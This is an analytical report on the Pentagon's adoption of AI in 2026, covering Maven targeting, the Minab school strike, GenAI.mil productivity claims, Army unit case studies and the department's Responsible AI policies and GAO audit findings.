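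Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude went on to power Maven's text functions. Users can ask it about documents they upload, or build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Such interpretations are much harder to check than a yellow box around a lorry, which an analyst can verify by looking at the picture.

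### A hundred thousand users

Mazol said on 22 September that more than 100,000 people used Maven (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). That is about 6 percent of the 1.7 million AI users Michael claimed.

The two groups surely overlap. The same intelligence officer might use Maven on the secret network and ChatGPT to edit a performance review.

Not all Maven users plan strikes. All the combatant commands use the system, and staff are now applying it to logistics, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). But the count of 100,000 Maven users leaves out people who use other intelligence software, or drones with AI on board. Maven's users make up roughly 3 or 4 percent of the department's workforce. The share who use any AI for intelligence or fighting must be higher, but it could come close to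 half the department only if there were an enormous number of uncounted users.

| Date | Maven users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol, in Harper |
| 14 May 2026 | Over 50,000 | Stanley |
| 22 September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol, in Harper |

Maven was growing at least as fast before the war with Iran, to which Mazol credited the growth, though the war may have helped. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become about 50,000 in January 2026, which is Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 in late September. "Over 100,000" is on that trend or a little below it.

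Stanley's testimony is harder to explain. He reported a four-fold increase in users and a total of "over 50 thousand" in May, but the total was already 50,000 in January, so it could not have quadrupled since then. He may have meant people active on a given day, or users in Central Command alone.

The count is also about to become less informative. The Marine Corps has told its commands to give all authorised personnel their own Maven accounts from 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). A person familiar with the work told Vincent that this would cover the unclassified, secret and top-secret versions. If officials count accounts, the total will jump even if the marines don't log in.

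The department plainly expects to keep Maven. In 2025 it raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and for fiscal year 2027 it asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing battles. In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it an established place in the budget. He also moved its oversight to the CDAO, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

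### Thirteen thousand targets

Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026. Stanley told Congress that Maven and the department's data platform had "in just weeks" enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House account of 8 April that gives the same number for the first 38 days, an average of about 340 targets a day. American forces struck more than 1,000 on the first day, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

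Stanley also said the systems had compressed targeting "from days into seconds". In the same statement he said they had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different stages of the work. Software can search a large set of images in seconds, but people can't properly review a target and approve a strike that quickly. In September Stanley made a more modest claim, that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now got them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

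Independent reporting confirms that the military used Maven heavily. According to the Washington Examiner, The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations. Reporters disagree about what Claude did. The Decoder wrote that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Part of the disagreement is probably about wording. If Claude reads a hundred reports and puts a radar station at the top of a list, one reporter may call that suggesting a target and another sorting documents.

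No official has said how many of the 13,000 targets AI found. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Central Command had compiled lists of fixed Iranian sites over decades, so the military knew about many of the targets long before the war. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. For a naval base that has stood in the same place for thirty years, Maven would help by speeding up the planning.

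The White House said all the targets were legitimate military ones. News organisations disputed this after documenting damage to civilian buildings, and the worst case involved a school.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that they were two American cruise missiles and that they killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead are higher.

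Early reports mostly blamed people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". The school had once been part of a military compound, and American records still described it that way. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintained the target lists. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets.

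In the autumn, Bloomberg reported that people involved in the military's internal review said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes's summary. They also said some Central Command staff had trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Congress had created an office for that kind of work, but Hegseth cut it back sharply soon after taking office, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

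These accounts are more consistent than the headlines suggest. People let a record go out of date, the software passed the error along, and other people trusted the result. "Human error" fairly describes how the mistake started, but not how it led to a missile strike.

Maven recommended the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. If they are right, Albergotti was too generous when he wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. He has a point that software could have caught it, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Either Maven did not make those checks at the time, or nobody acted on the results.

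The Pentagon's findings might settle whether staff trusted Maven too much. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). As of 23 October, the department had not announced a release date, so the evidence that staff trusted Maven too much comes from anonymous sources who were apparently close to the review.

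### Frontier models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to use the products of eight companies in classified settings: SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Not all of these products are chatbots. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have well-known frontier models, and Reflection is a start-up that develops models. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon were included at least partly for their data centres, and Nvidia is best known for its chips.

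One purpose is to help analysts combine what different intelligence agencies collect. Another is to have more than one supplier. Claude had been the only frontier model on the classified network, which became a serious problem when the department fell out with Anthropic. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the agreements a necessity and said it was "long overdue that the Pentagon has access to these systems". There is a good practical case for this. Before the agreements, someone writing award citations could choose from a growing range of government chatbots, while an analyst studying Iranian missiles on the secret network had a single frontier model, which the department was trying to remove. Kahn's point about access doesn't settle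 which jobs the military should give the models, however.

Installing a model also takes much longer than signing an agreement. Michael said he could not simply switch to another supplier because classified systems are "sophisticated, protective systems that take a lot of work to integrate on". On 22 September, almost five months after the announcement, Mazol was still saying that frontier models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks. He said they would also go to special access programs, whose secrets require separate permission even for people with a top-secret clearance, Harper reported. Some of the new models may already have been running in places by then. But Mazol's wording suggests that general access had not arrived, so it can't have contributed much to the total Michael gave in August.

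It is also unclear which model has taken over Claude's work in Maven. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Klare wrote in May that the department had recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic, but CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven. Palantir says its software works with many models, but someone would still have to test whether the replacement reads intelligence reports as reliably as Claude did.

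Secure computing power is another limit. Mazol said the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It wants Congress to pay for government-owned centres under the AI Arsenal plan, which was still before lawmakers in September. Until it has more of this capacity, the department can more easily install a finished commercial model on a secret network than train a model on secret data.

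### What have the projects produced?

The strategy's warfighting and intelligence projects have so far led to tests and partnerships but few published results. Stanley told Congress in May that the CDAO was testing Swarm Forge's partly autonomous drone swarms with two other Pentagon drone programmes. Ender's Foundry, the simulation project, was using data from live exercises with help from DARPA, the department's advanced research agency. Indo-Pacific Command was helping to lead Agent Network and Project Grant.

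The main obstacle Stanley described for the intelligence projects was legal. Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, while Title 50 covers much of intelligence work, and staff can find it hard to move data between work done under each. For example, an intelligence agency might learn how an enemy radar changes frequency, but engineers could use that to design a jammer only if they were allowed to see it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons faster. Stanley said the project was breaking down the barriers but named no weapon that had resulted from it.

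A convincing result would be, for example, a drone swarm that beat a well-trained human team, or a tactic that worked in the field after a simulation suggested it. Stanley gave no such results in May, and the later announcements about Agent Network and Swarm Forge included none. Some results may be secret, and most of the projects were less than a year old in December 2026.

The clearest progress is in work that started outside the seven projects. European Command and the CDAO adapted Maven into a command system intended to replace the older shared map of where forces are. Stanley called it the "gold standard" for collaboration between different parts of a headquarters, though he was praising his own office's product. Commanders can now use it and compare it with what they had before. Indo-Pacific Command is also developing an AI tool for deciding how to keep its forces supplied.

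Managing supplies may turn out to be one of the more useful applications of AI, because finding targets faster doesn't help much if the missiles run out. Stanley said in September that the department was already "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data. The war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day view of munitions stocks.

### Speed and the people who check

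Officials argue that AI lets commanders act before the enemy can. Cooper said in March that the tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Speed clearly matters against a mobile launcher, because a correct location becomes useless once the launcher drives away.

The military also collects far more material than people can review unaided, so much of it would go unseen without AI. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Critics who compare Maven with careful human study of every image are using a standard that people never met.

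AI can greatly reduce the number of staff needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best-regarded targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction would matter.

The same comparison shows why critics worry. Spending half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a twelve-hour shift. A team of 20 would have only about 14 minutes per target, even if they did nothing else. Central Command surely had more people than that, and it had prepared many of its targets long before the war. Still, if the department counts a smaller team as a success, it is also removing people who could have noticed a mistake.

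Those who remain may check less carefully because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have reason to doubt it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approving targets "could end up just being a mere formality", Klare reported. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and an early leader of Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

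A strike can also be mistaken when the software is accurate. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, people misjudged the vehicle as a threat, and more accurate vehicle detection would not have prevented that error.

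The usual reply is that people remain in charge. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators in April. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Keeping people in charge addresses the fear that software will launch missiles by itself, but not the risk of over-reliance, where a person makes a bad final decision because they trust the software too much.

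Central Command has a better reply, which is to use AI to check targets as well as find them. After Minab, it worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also added more public information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. Such checks might well have identified the school as civilian. But Maven can't correct the military's official databases, so unless someone fixes the record, the next planner who looks up the site may see the same wrong label.

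Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, in his view, crash less often than human drivers. The analogy is fair in principle, but the department has published no equivalent of crashes per mile, such as the rate of mistaken strikes with and without Maven. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's software in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased. That does not prove the software caused the increase, because the military still keeps secret which strikes used it.

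## Has it made the department's work faster or better?

Hegseth told staff that he expected AI tools to make the department faster and more efficient in his letter introducing GenAI.mil, according to Lopez. Officials have since described some very large time savings, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and they have published too little detail for outsiders to check their claims.

| Claim | Compared with | Evidence of quality | Published method |
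|---|---|---|---|
| AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours | 200 staff hours, for an unnamed report | None | None |
| A short-staffed team wrote its best report in five years | The team's own earlier reports | The team's opinion | None |
| Staff have cut "many tasks" to days | Months, for unnamed tasks | None | None |
| An Army corps wrote its orders in about six weeks | The usual nine to 12 months | None | None |
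| Staff built more than 100,000 agents | Nothing | None | Only a definition of a "session" |

### Two stories about reports to Congress

The 200-hour claim comes from Michael's talk at the Hudson Institute on 12 June. He spoke as an imagined employee who loads "all the papers" into the chatbot and gets a draft in five hours, DefenseScoop reported. He didn't name a report or say that anyone had timed one.

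His example also begins after someone has collected the papers and ends with a draft. If the 200 hours included everything from tracking down figures to collecting signatures, he was comparing the time for the whole job with the time for part of it.

Congress asked for about 1,400 of these reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each of the 1,400, the total would be 273,000 hours a year, or about 130 full-time jobs. That saving is worthwhile, but it equals about one job in 23,000 in a workforce of 3 million. AI would have to speed up a great deal of other work to make the department as a whole noticeably more efficient.

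Glassman's story is about a real report, though he didn't identify it either. He told the short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil, and about a week later the team told him the result was "the best report we've written in the past five years", according to DefenseScoop. The team was judging its own work and speaking to the boss who had told it to use the tool. The congressional staff who had read the earlier reports would be better judges. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* attributed Glassman's instruction to Michael, so some readers may have thought the two stories were the same.

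Glassman's story is still some evidence that AI helped. The team had lost people, and without AI it might have sent Congress a thin or late report. A chatbot can be useful to a short-staffed team even if it doesn't write as well as a full team would.

### From months to days

The department's broadest claim is that staff are "cutting many tasks from months to days". It appeared on 1 May in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, and the CDAO repeated it word for word in June. Neither announcement includes an example of such a task. A Pentagon official who made the same claim to the Washington Examiner described the evidence as "numerous anecdotes".

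In the one example the official gave, the XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write its orders for Latin America in about six weeks, instead of the usual nine to 12 months. That is roughly six to nine times as fast, which would be impressive, though the work still took weeks rather than days.

It also measures calendar time. A long order can spend most of its nine months waiting for other offices to comment, and a commander who wants it urgently can shorten the wait without AI. The official didn't say how many hours people spent on the earlier orders or the new ones, or whether the new ones were as thorough.

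The CDAO also said in June that GAMECHANGER, the policy search tool, often cuts research "from months down to hours". But GAMECHANGER is older than GenAI.mil, so any time savings began before the new site opened.

An earlier Army claim shows how officials can arrive at such figures. The U.S. Army said its Ask Sage workspace, a separate tool, had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. The Army assumed that a person would need ten minutes for each, or 50,000 hours in total, which it converted to "5.7 years". That is for one person working day and night; a full-time employee would need 24 years, so the Army understated the saving implied by its own assumption. But it gave no sign of having timed anyone, and it left out the time needed to check the updates. Checking each description for one minute would take 5,000 hours, which would still leave a saving of 90 percent if a minute is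 long enough to spot a mistake.

### What staff do with their agents

Staff had built more than 103,000 agents by mid-April, about five weeks after the department gave them the tool, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). They had run those agents in 1.1 million sessions. A session is one person using one agent once, so the average agent had run about eleven times. Some of those runs must have been builders testing their own agents.

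An official said staff were currently running about 180,000 sessions a week, which is lower than the average of roughly 220,000 since the launch. Perhaps some people tried the tool while it was new and then stopped.

These totals conflict with the figure of 870,000 agent sessions that Michael's office posted on LinkedIn in May. A running total can't fall, so the office may have been using a count from early April.

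Some of the most popular agents draft standard staff documents. These include after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Users are supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

Other uses are smaller. Highland, in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, described a July class at an Air Force base in Oklahoma where instructors showed how to build an agent that answers questions from a single document, such as the rules on uniforms. Supervisors in different squadrons may currently read the same rule differently. If they use the same agent, they should get the same answer, which is a benefit, although they will all get it wrong if the agent misreads the rule.

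Highland wrote that such an agent "will ideally" answer in seconds, and one lieutenant came hoping to free up time in the day. Neither gave a measurement, and the number of agents isn't one, because it doesn't show whether anyone used the drafts.

### How three Army units use AI

The clearest example on GenAI.mil itself is the 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas. According to DVIDS's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI* (2026), the brigade put three agents into use on 8 April. They help with the documents that the Army needs before it can award a contract:

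1. One agent helps write the market research report, which looks at who could supply what a unit needs and on what terms.
2. Another helps draft the performance work statement, which tells the contractor what results to deliver.
3. The last reviews the work statement for compliance with the rules.

Contract specialists and the units requesting purchases can both use the agents. Other contracting offices can copy the instructions and adapt them to their own templates.

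The brigade says these documents are now better and faster to produce, but it gives no figures. One Gemini agent may also be checking what another wrote, so if the model gets a rule wrong in the draft, it could miss the mistake in the review.

The most detailed account comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used AI during a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie served on its staff and described the work for the Modern War Institute at West Point:

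1. The staff gave an AI tool the order from division headquarters, and the tool listed the tasks, limits and deadlines in it. Within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a warning order, the advance notice that lets them start preparing.
2. A separate tool drafted the mission analysis, which sets out what the brigade has to do and under what conditions.
3. The commander, the operations officer and the plans officer worked out the plan at a map. They didn't ask AI for options.
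4. The plans officer talked through the plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed it.
5. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format.
6. The officers checked the draft. The brigade's executive officer also had AI generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

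The brigade produced three complete orders this way, in about 23 hours each. The captains wrote that most brigades are much slower at the training centre, but they didn't say how slow. No other brigade planned the same missions without AI. The captains also didn't name the tools, so the brigade may not have used GenAI.mil.

The captains' account is more convincing than the official claims because they also listed what went wrong. The AI tools got unit names wrong and swapped the lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement. They also invented names for control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warned that any of these errors, in a published order, could lead troops to fire on their own side. They wrote that section chiefs caught the errors because the chiefs refused to trust the drafts, but the list can't include errors that nobody noticed.

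The personnel section of the 1st Armored Division at Fort Bliss, Texas, used an AI tool to analyse thousands of soldiers' pay records, find the three most common problems and predict when they would occur, according to *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge* (Moore, 2026). Doing the analysis by hand would have taken weeks. The staff then wrote a one-page guide for commanders on how to fix the problems. Moore gives no count of pay problems before and after the guide went out, so the article doesn't show whether they fell. The division's logistics chief also said AI saved about five days in preparing draft orders. As at Fort Polk, it is unclear whether the tool was GenAI.mil.

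There is less detail about the units that the GenAI.mil Task Force has helped. The team has begun deploying agents at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and Michael's office wrote on LinkedIn that members had joined the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps to cut workflows "from days to minutes", Collins reported. That was the goal, and the office didn't name a workflow or say how long one takes now. The team also won a programming contest against 56 others, which is good evidence that it can build software quickly but not that the units work faster.

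Some of the 82nd's gains came from another source. One of its intelligence battalions built its own tools in Maven to combine records on people and equipment, and its leaders told DefenseScoop that the tools reduced staff work.

### Has anyone tested it?

There appears to be no published trial comparing people who use GenAI.mil with similar people who don't, whether from the armed services, universities or RAND, a research organisation that often works for the military. The available studies are forecasts and small trials of other tools.

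*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a Wharton School analysis from August 2025, estimated that generative AI could raise the productivity of the department's full-time troops and civilians by up to 17 percent per hour worked. It took the gains that earlier studies had found in private-sector jobs, matched those jobs to military ones, and applied the gains to a working year of 2,080 hours. For one person, a 17 percent gain comes to about 350 hours a year.

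This is a reasonable way to make a forecast, but it assumes that a military clerk gains as much from AI as the closest civilian equivalent. The forecast also came out before GenAI.mil opened, so it isn't evidence of what the site has done.

The organisers of a military planning course described in War on the Rocks judged an AI tool by asking participants about it and looking at how often they used it. Use fell as the planning went on. Participants who kept using the tool reported better answers, but those who found it helpful were also the most likely to keep using it, so their reports can't show whether continued use improved the answers.

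In a staff exercise described in the Small Wars Journal, summaries produced with AI averaged 20 pages, while those from earlier years had rarely run to more than three. The article presents this as greater depth, and the longer summaries did cover more, including how to reallocate aircraft supporting ground troops. But a commander who has time for only three pages would need someone to shorten them.

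AI is also better at some parts of staff work than others. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) found that a system called Donovan was weak at calculation and at reasoning about maps. Some of the errors at Fort Polk were of the same kind. Newer models may well do better, but the time AI saves on a written summary can't be used to predict how much it saves on a plan full of routes and distances.

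### Why faster drafting may not mean more output

Drafting is only part of the work on a report. Suppose a report takes 100 hours, 40 for drafting and 60 for gathering figures, answering comments and getting approval. If AI makes the drafting ten times faster, the report still takes 64 hours, about a third less than before. And if the general who signs the reports can read only two a week, the office can't send out more than that, however quickly it drafts them.

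Rogelberg cites analysts who found that AI was saving workers up to an hour a day, but that productivity gains were modest at best. The analysts blamed low adoption, since only about a fifth of American companies were using AI. If they are right, gains should be larger at the Pentagon, where around half the staff have at least tried it. But if the obstacle is what happens after a draft is written, getting the other half to use AI won't help much.

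### Errors, checking and Congress

If Michael's numbers are anywhere near right, finding the mistakes in an AI-written report is unlikely to use up the time saved, though this is a common objection to such reports. Checking would have to take 195 hours to cancel the saving, so a team could spend a full working week on it and still save a lot of time.

But drafting a report also teaches officials enough to check it. An official who spends 200 hours on a report learns which figures are unreliable and which office supplied them. Someone who receives a finished draft may not know where to look for errors, and after a few years the office may have nobody who does. Michael responded to worries about mistakes by saying that there is "risk in everything" and that GenAI.mil has guardrails. He compared its rules to those for a web browser. Such rules can stop staff from looking up forbidden things,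 but they won't catch a wrong number in a table.

Congress orders reports partly to make officials examine a programme and answer for it, and a fluent draft can hide that nobody did. For example, if a report blames suppliers for late aircraft deliveries because last year's report did, lawmakers may miss a new cause of the delays.

Michael's answer is fair: many of these reports are repetitive and keep people from more valuable work. It seems sensible to let AI update a table of training numbers that changes little from year to year. Congress could save even more time by not asking for reports that nobody reads. The case for AI is much weaker when lawmakers want an official's judgement, such as whether a weapon is ready to buy.

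### What a sound test would compare

Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all of the gains. He compared the task to measuring what the department gained when it replaced typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. He is probably right about the department as a whole, because too much else has changed, including the war with Iran and a resignation programme through which it lost what he called "really, really good people". An office that produces the same reports with fewer staff may have managed it by using AI, working longer hours or dropping other work.

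Single tasks are much easier to measure. The 418th can already share its agents with other contracting offices. The Army could draw lots to decide which offices get them now and which get them in six months, then compare the two groups over that period. It would need to record:

- all the staff hours spent on each contract, including checking and corrections
- the number of days from a unit's request to the award
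- how often the Army had to amend the contract because the documents were wrong
- how experienced contracting officers grade the documents, without knowing which ones AI helped to write

The same method would work for the GenAI.mil training course, because it has a waiting list, and for the task force, because it can only visit a few units at a time. The task force should also send experts to some units without the chatbot, since an outsider who spends a week with a supply section may speed up its work just by asking why it fills in the same form twice.

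The committee staff who receive the reports to Congress could grade them. The Army's Command and General Staff College has already tried something similar with a different tool. Its experiment, described in the Small Wars Journal, tested whether AI could produce mission analysis as good as a human staff's, a question Glassman's team answered for itself.

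## What rules and checks apply?

Staff who use GenAI.mil have only a few rules to learn, mostly about what they may type in. The department has written much more for the people who design, buy and test AI systems, and has a separate policy on weapons that can pick their own targets.

### What a user may enter

Staff may enter most office documents into GenAI.mil but nothing classified, and the services can add limits of their own.

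| Material | May a user enter it? |
|---|---|
| A published regulation | Yes |
| A draft contract that the public may not see | Yes |
| A sailor's medical record | No. The site's security grade covers it, but the Navy forbids it |
| A secret strike plan | No |

The department's ethical principles hold people responsible for how they use AI, and the site tells them to double-check every answer. If a clerk copies a wrong allowance from Gemini into a letter, neither the clerk nor the officer who signs the letter can blame the chatbot. An investigator could look for the saved conversation, but the soldier who receives the letter would have no reason to suspect one exists.

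The department offers a training course but can't have required it for access, since only about 3 percent of users had signed up for it by June. Some users will have learned the rules from their own units, but many probably know only what they remember from the banner at the top of the page.

### Five principles and six tenets

The department calls its general policy Responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, traces the policy through a series of documents that began in 2019. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles:

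- **Responsible:** people use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how a system works and can check its data, design and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
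- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

These principles are easiest to apply to a system with one use. Testers can run software on a thousand drone images and count the vehicles it misses. A chatbot that drafts contracts, explains the law of war and writes code is harder to test because it has so many uses.

Traceability is also difficult when a company keeps its methods secret. An Air Force official told GAO's auditors that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to the blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the audit at length.

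In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities for putting them into practice, which the department calls tenets.

| Tenet | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Governance | Bodies and procedures for overseeing AI, with clear responsibility |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing and monitoring, so that troops know when to rely on a system |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Managing risk from the first design through purchase and use |
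| Requirements validation | Writing Responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with universities, companies and allies |
| AI workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people with the right skills |

In 2022, a follow-up plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, split the six tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. The CDAO writes the guidance and supplies tools, while the services and agencies do most of the work and must find the people and money for it themselves. Naming someone to lead the remaining work was among the first tasks they completed.

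The 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the grounds that people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. Hegseth used the term differently in his January 2026 strategy. Under that heading, he told the department to use models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and to make objectivity a main criterion when buying them. He also told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his orders.

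In October, GAO still described the five principles as part of the department's approach, so Hegseth does not appear to have withdrawn them. But meeting the department's standard for Responsible AI could now mean either that a model is safe or that its supplier will let the military use it freely.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Directive 3000.09 is the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and before troops receive them.

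The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends a missile to find and destroy enemy radars in an area of desert. The commander may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, even though the missile picks which radar to hit. People can disagree about how much judgement is "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

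The policy is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce an updated directive within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has finished it or how much it changes the policy.

Neither version is likely to affect someone using GenAI.mil, because a chatbot that edits memos isn't a weapon. The Maven Smart System also falls largely outside the 2023 directive, because the department says a person chooses each target. The directive therefore does little to keep staff from trusting the software's recommendations too much, a problem described by people involved in the Minab review.

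### What GAO found

Congress asked for GAO's audit in a Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department: the five armed services, three agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

| Subject | Answers about the ten cases |
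|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports the organisations' answers on monitoring and requirements. Nearly every organisation had an oversight body or was creating one, but four had identified no operational risks in the system they chose to describe. This suggests that creating a committee is easier than deciding what it should look for. Some of those four systems may have been at an early stage, but that is also when risks are easiest to fix.

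GAO's findings on the department's central arrangements are more worrying. The Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from across the department are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

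The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is understaffed. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the others while the CDAO was reorganising after its move into Michael's office. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

Others may be doing the work while the post is empty. Two other CDAO branches deal with Responsible AI. One tests AI projects against existing policy to find gaps, and the other plans to collect lessons from across the department. The services also have their own staff. But officials described the division's job as building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", which is a lot of work for three people in a department this size.

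### How far the audit reaches

GAO cautioned that its survey can't show how common these problems are. The auditors looked at one case from each organisation, while the department had reported 378 in all by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) is right about the cases GAO examined, but the survey can't show whether the guidelines fail in a tenth of the department's projects or in most of them.

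The survey also closed almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it can't show how well the department oversees the site. GAO updated its descriptions of the cases to March 2026, but the answers in the table date from summer 2025. The figures for posts and unfinished work better reflect the present because they are from 2026, when the site already had more than a million users.

The 378 figure counts use cases, which GAO defines as specific scenarios in which someone uses AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI the department uses. GenAI.mil could count as one case with 1.7 million users, or each of its 100,000 agents could count separately.

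Outsiders can't check the list. Most federal agencies must compile an inventory of their AI use cases, but GAO has noted that the Defense Department is exempt. When GAO's auditors wanted examples of AI purchases for another review, they had to choose from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

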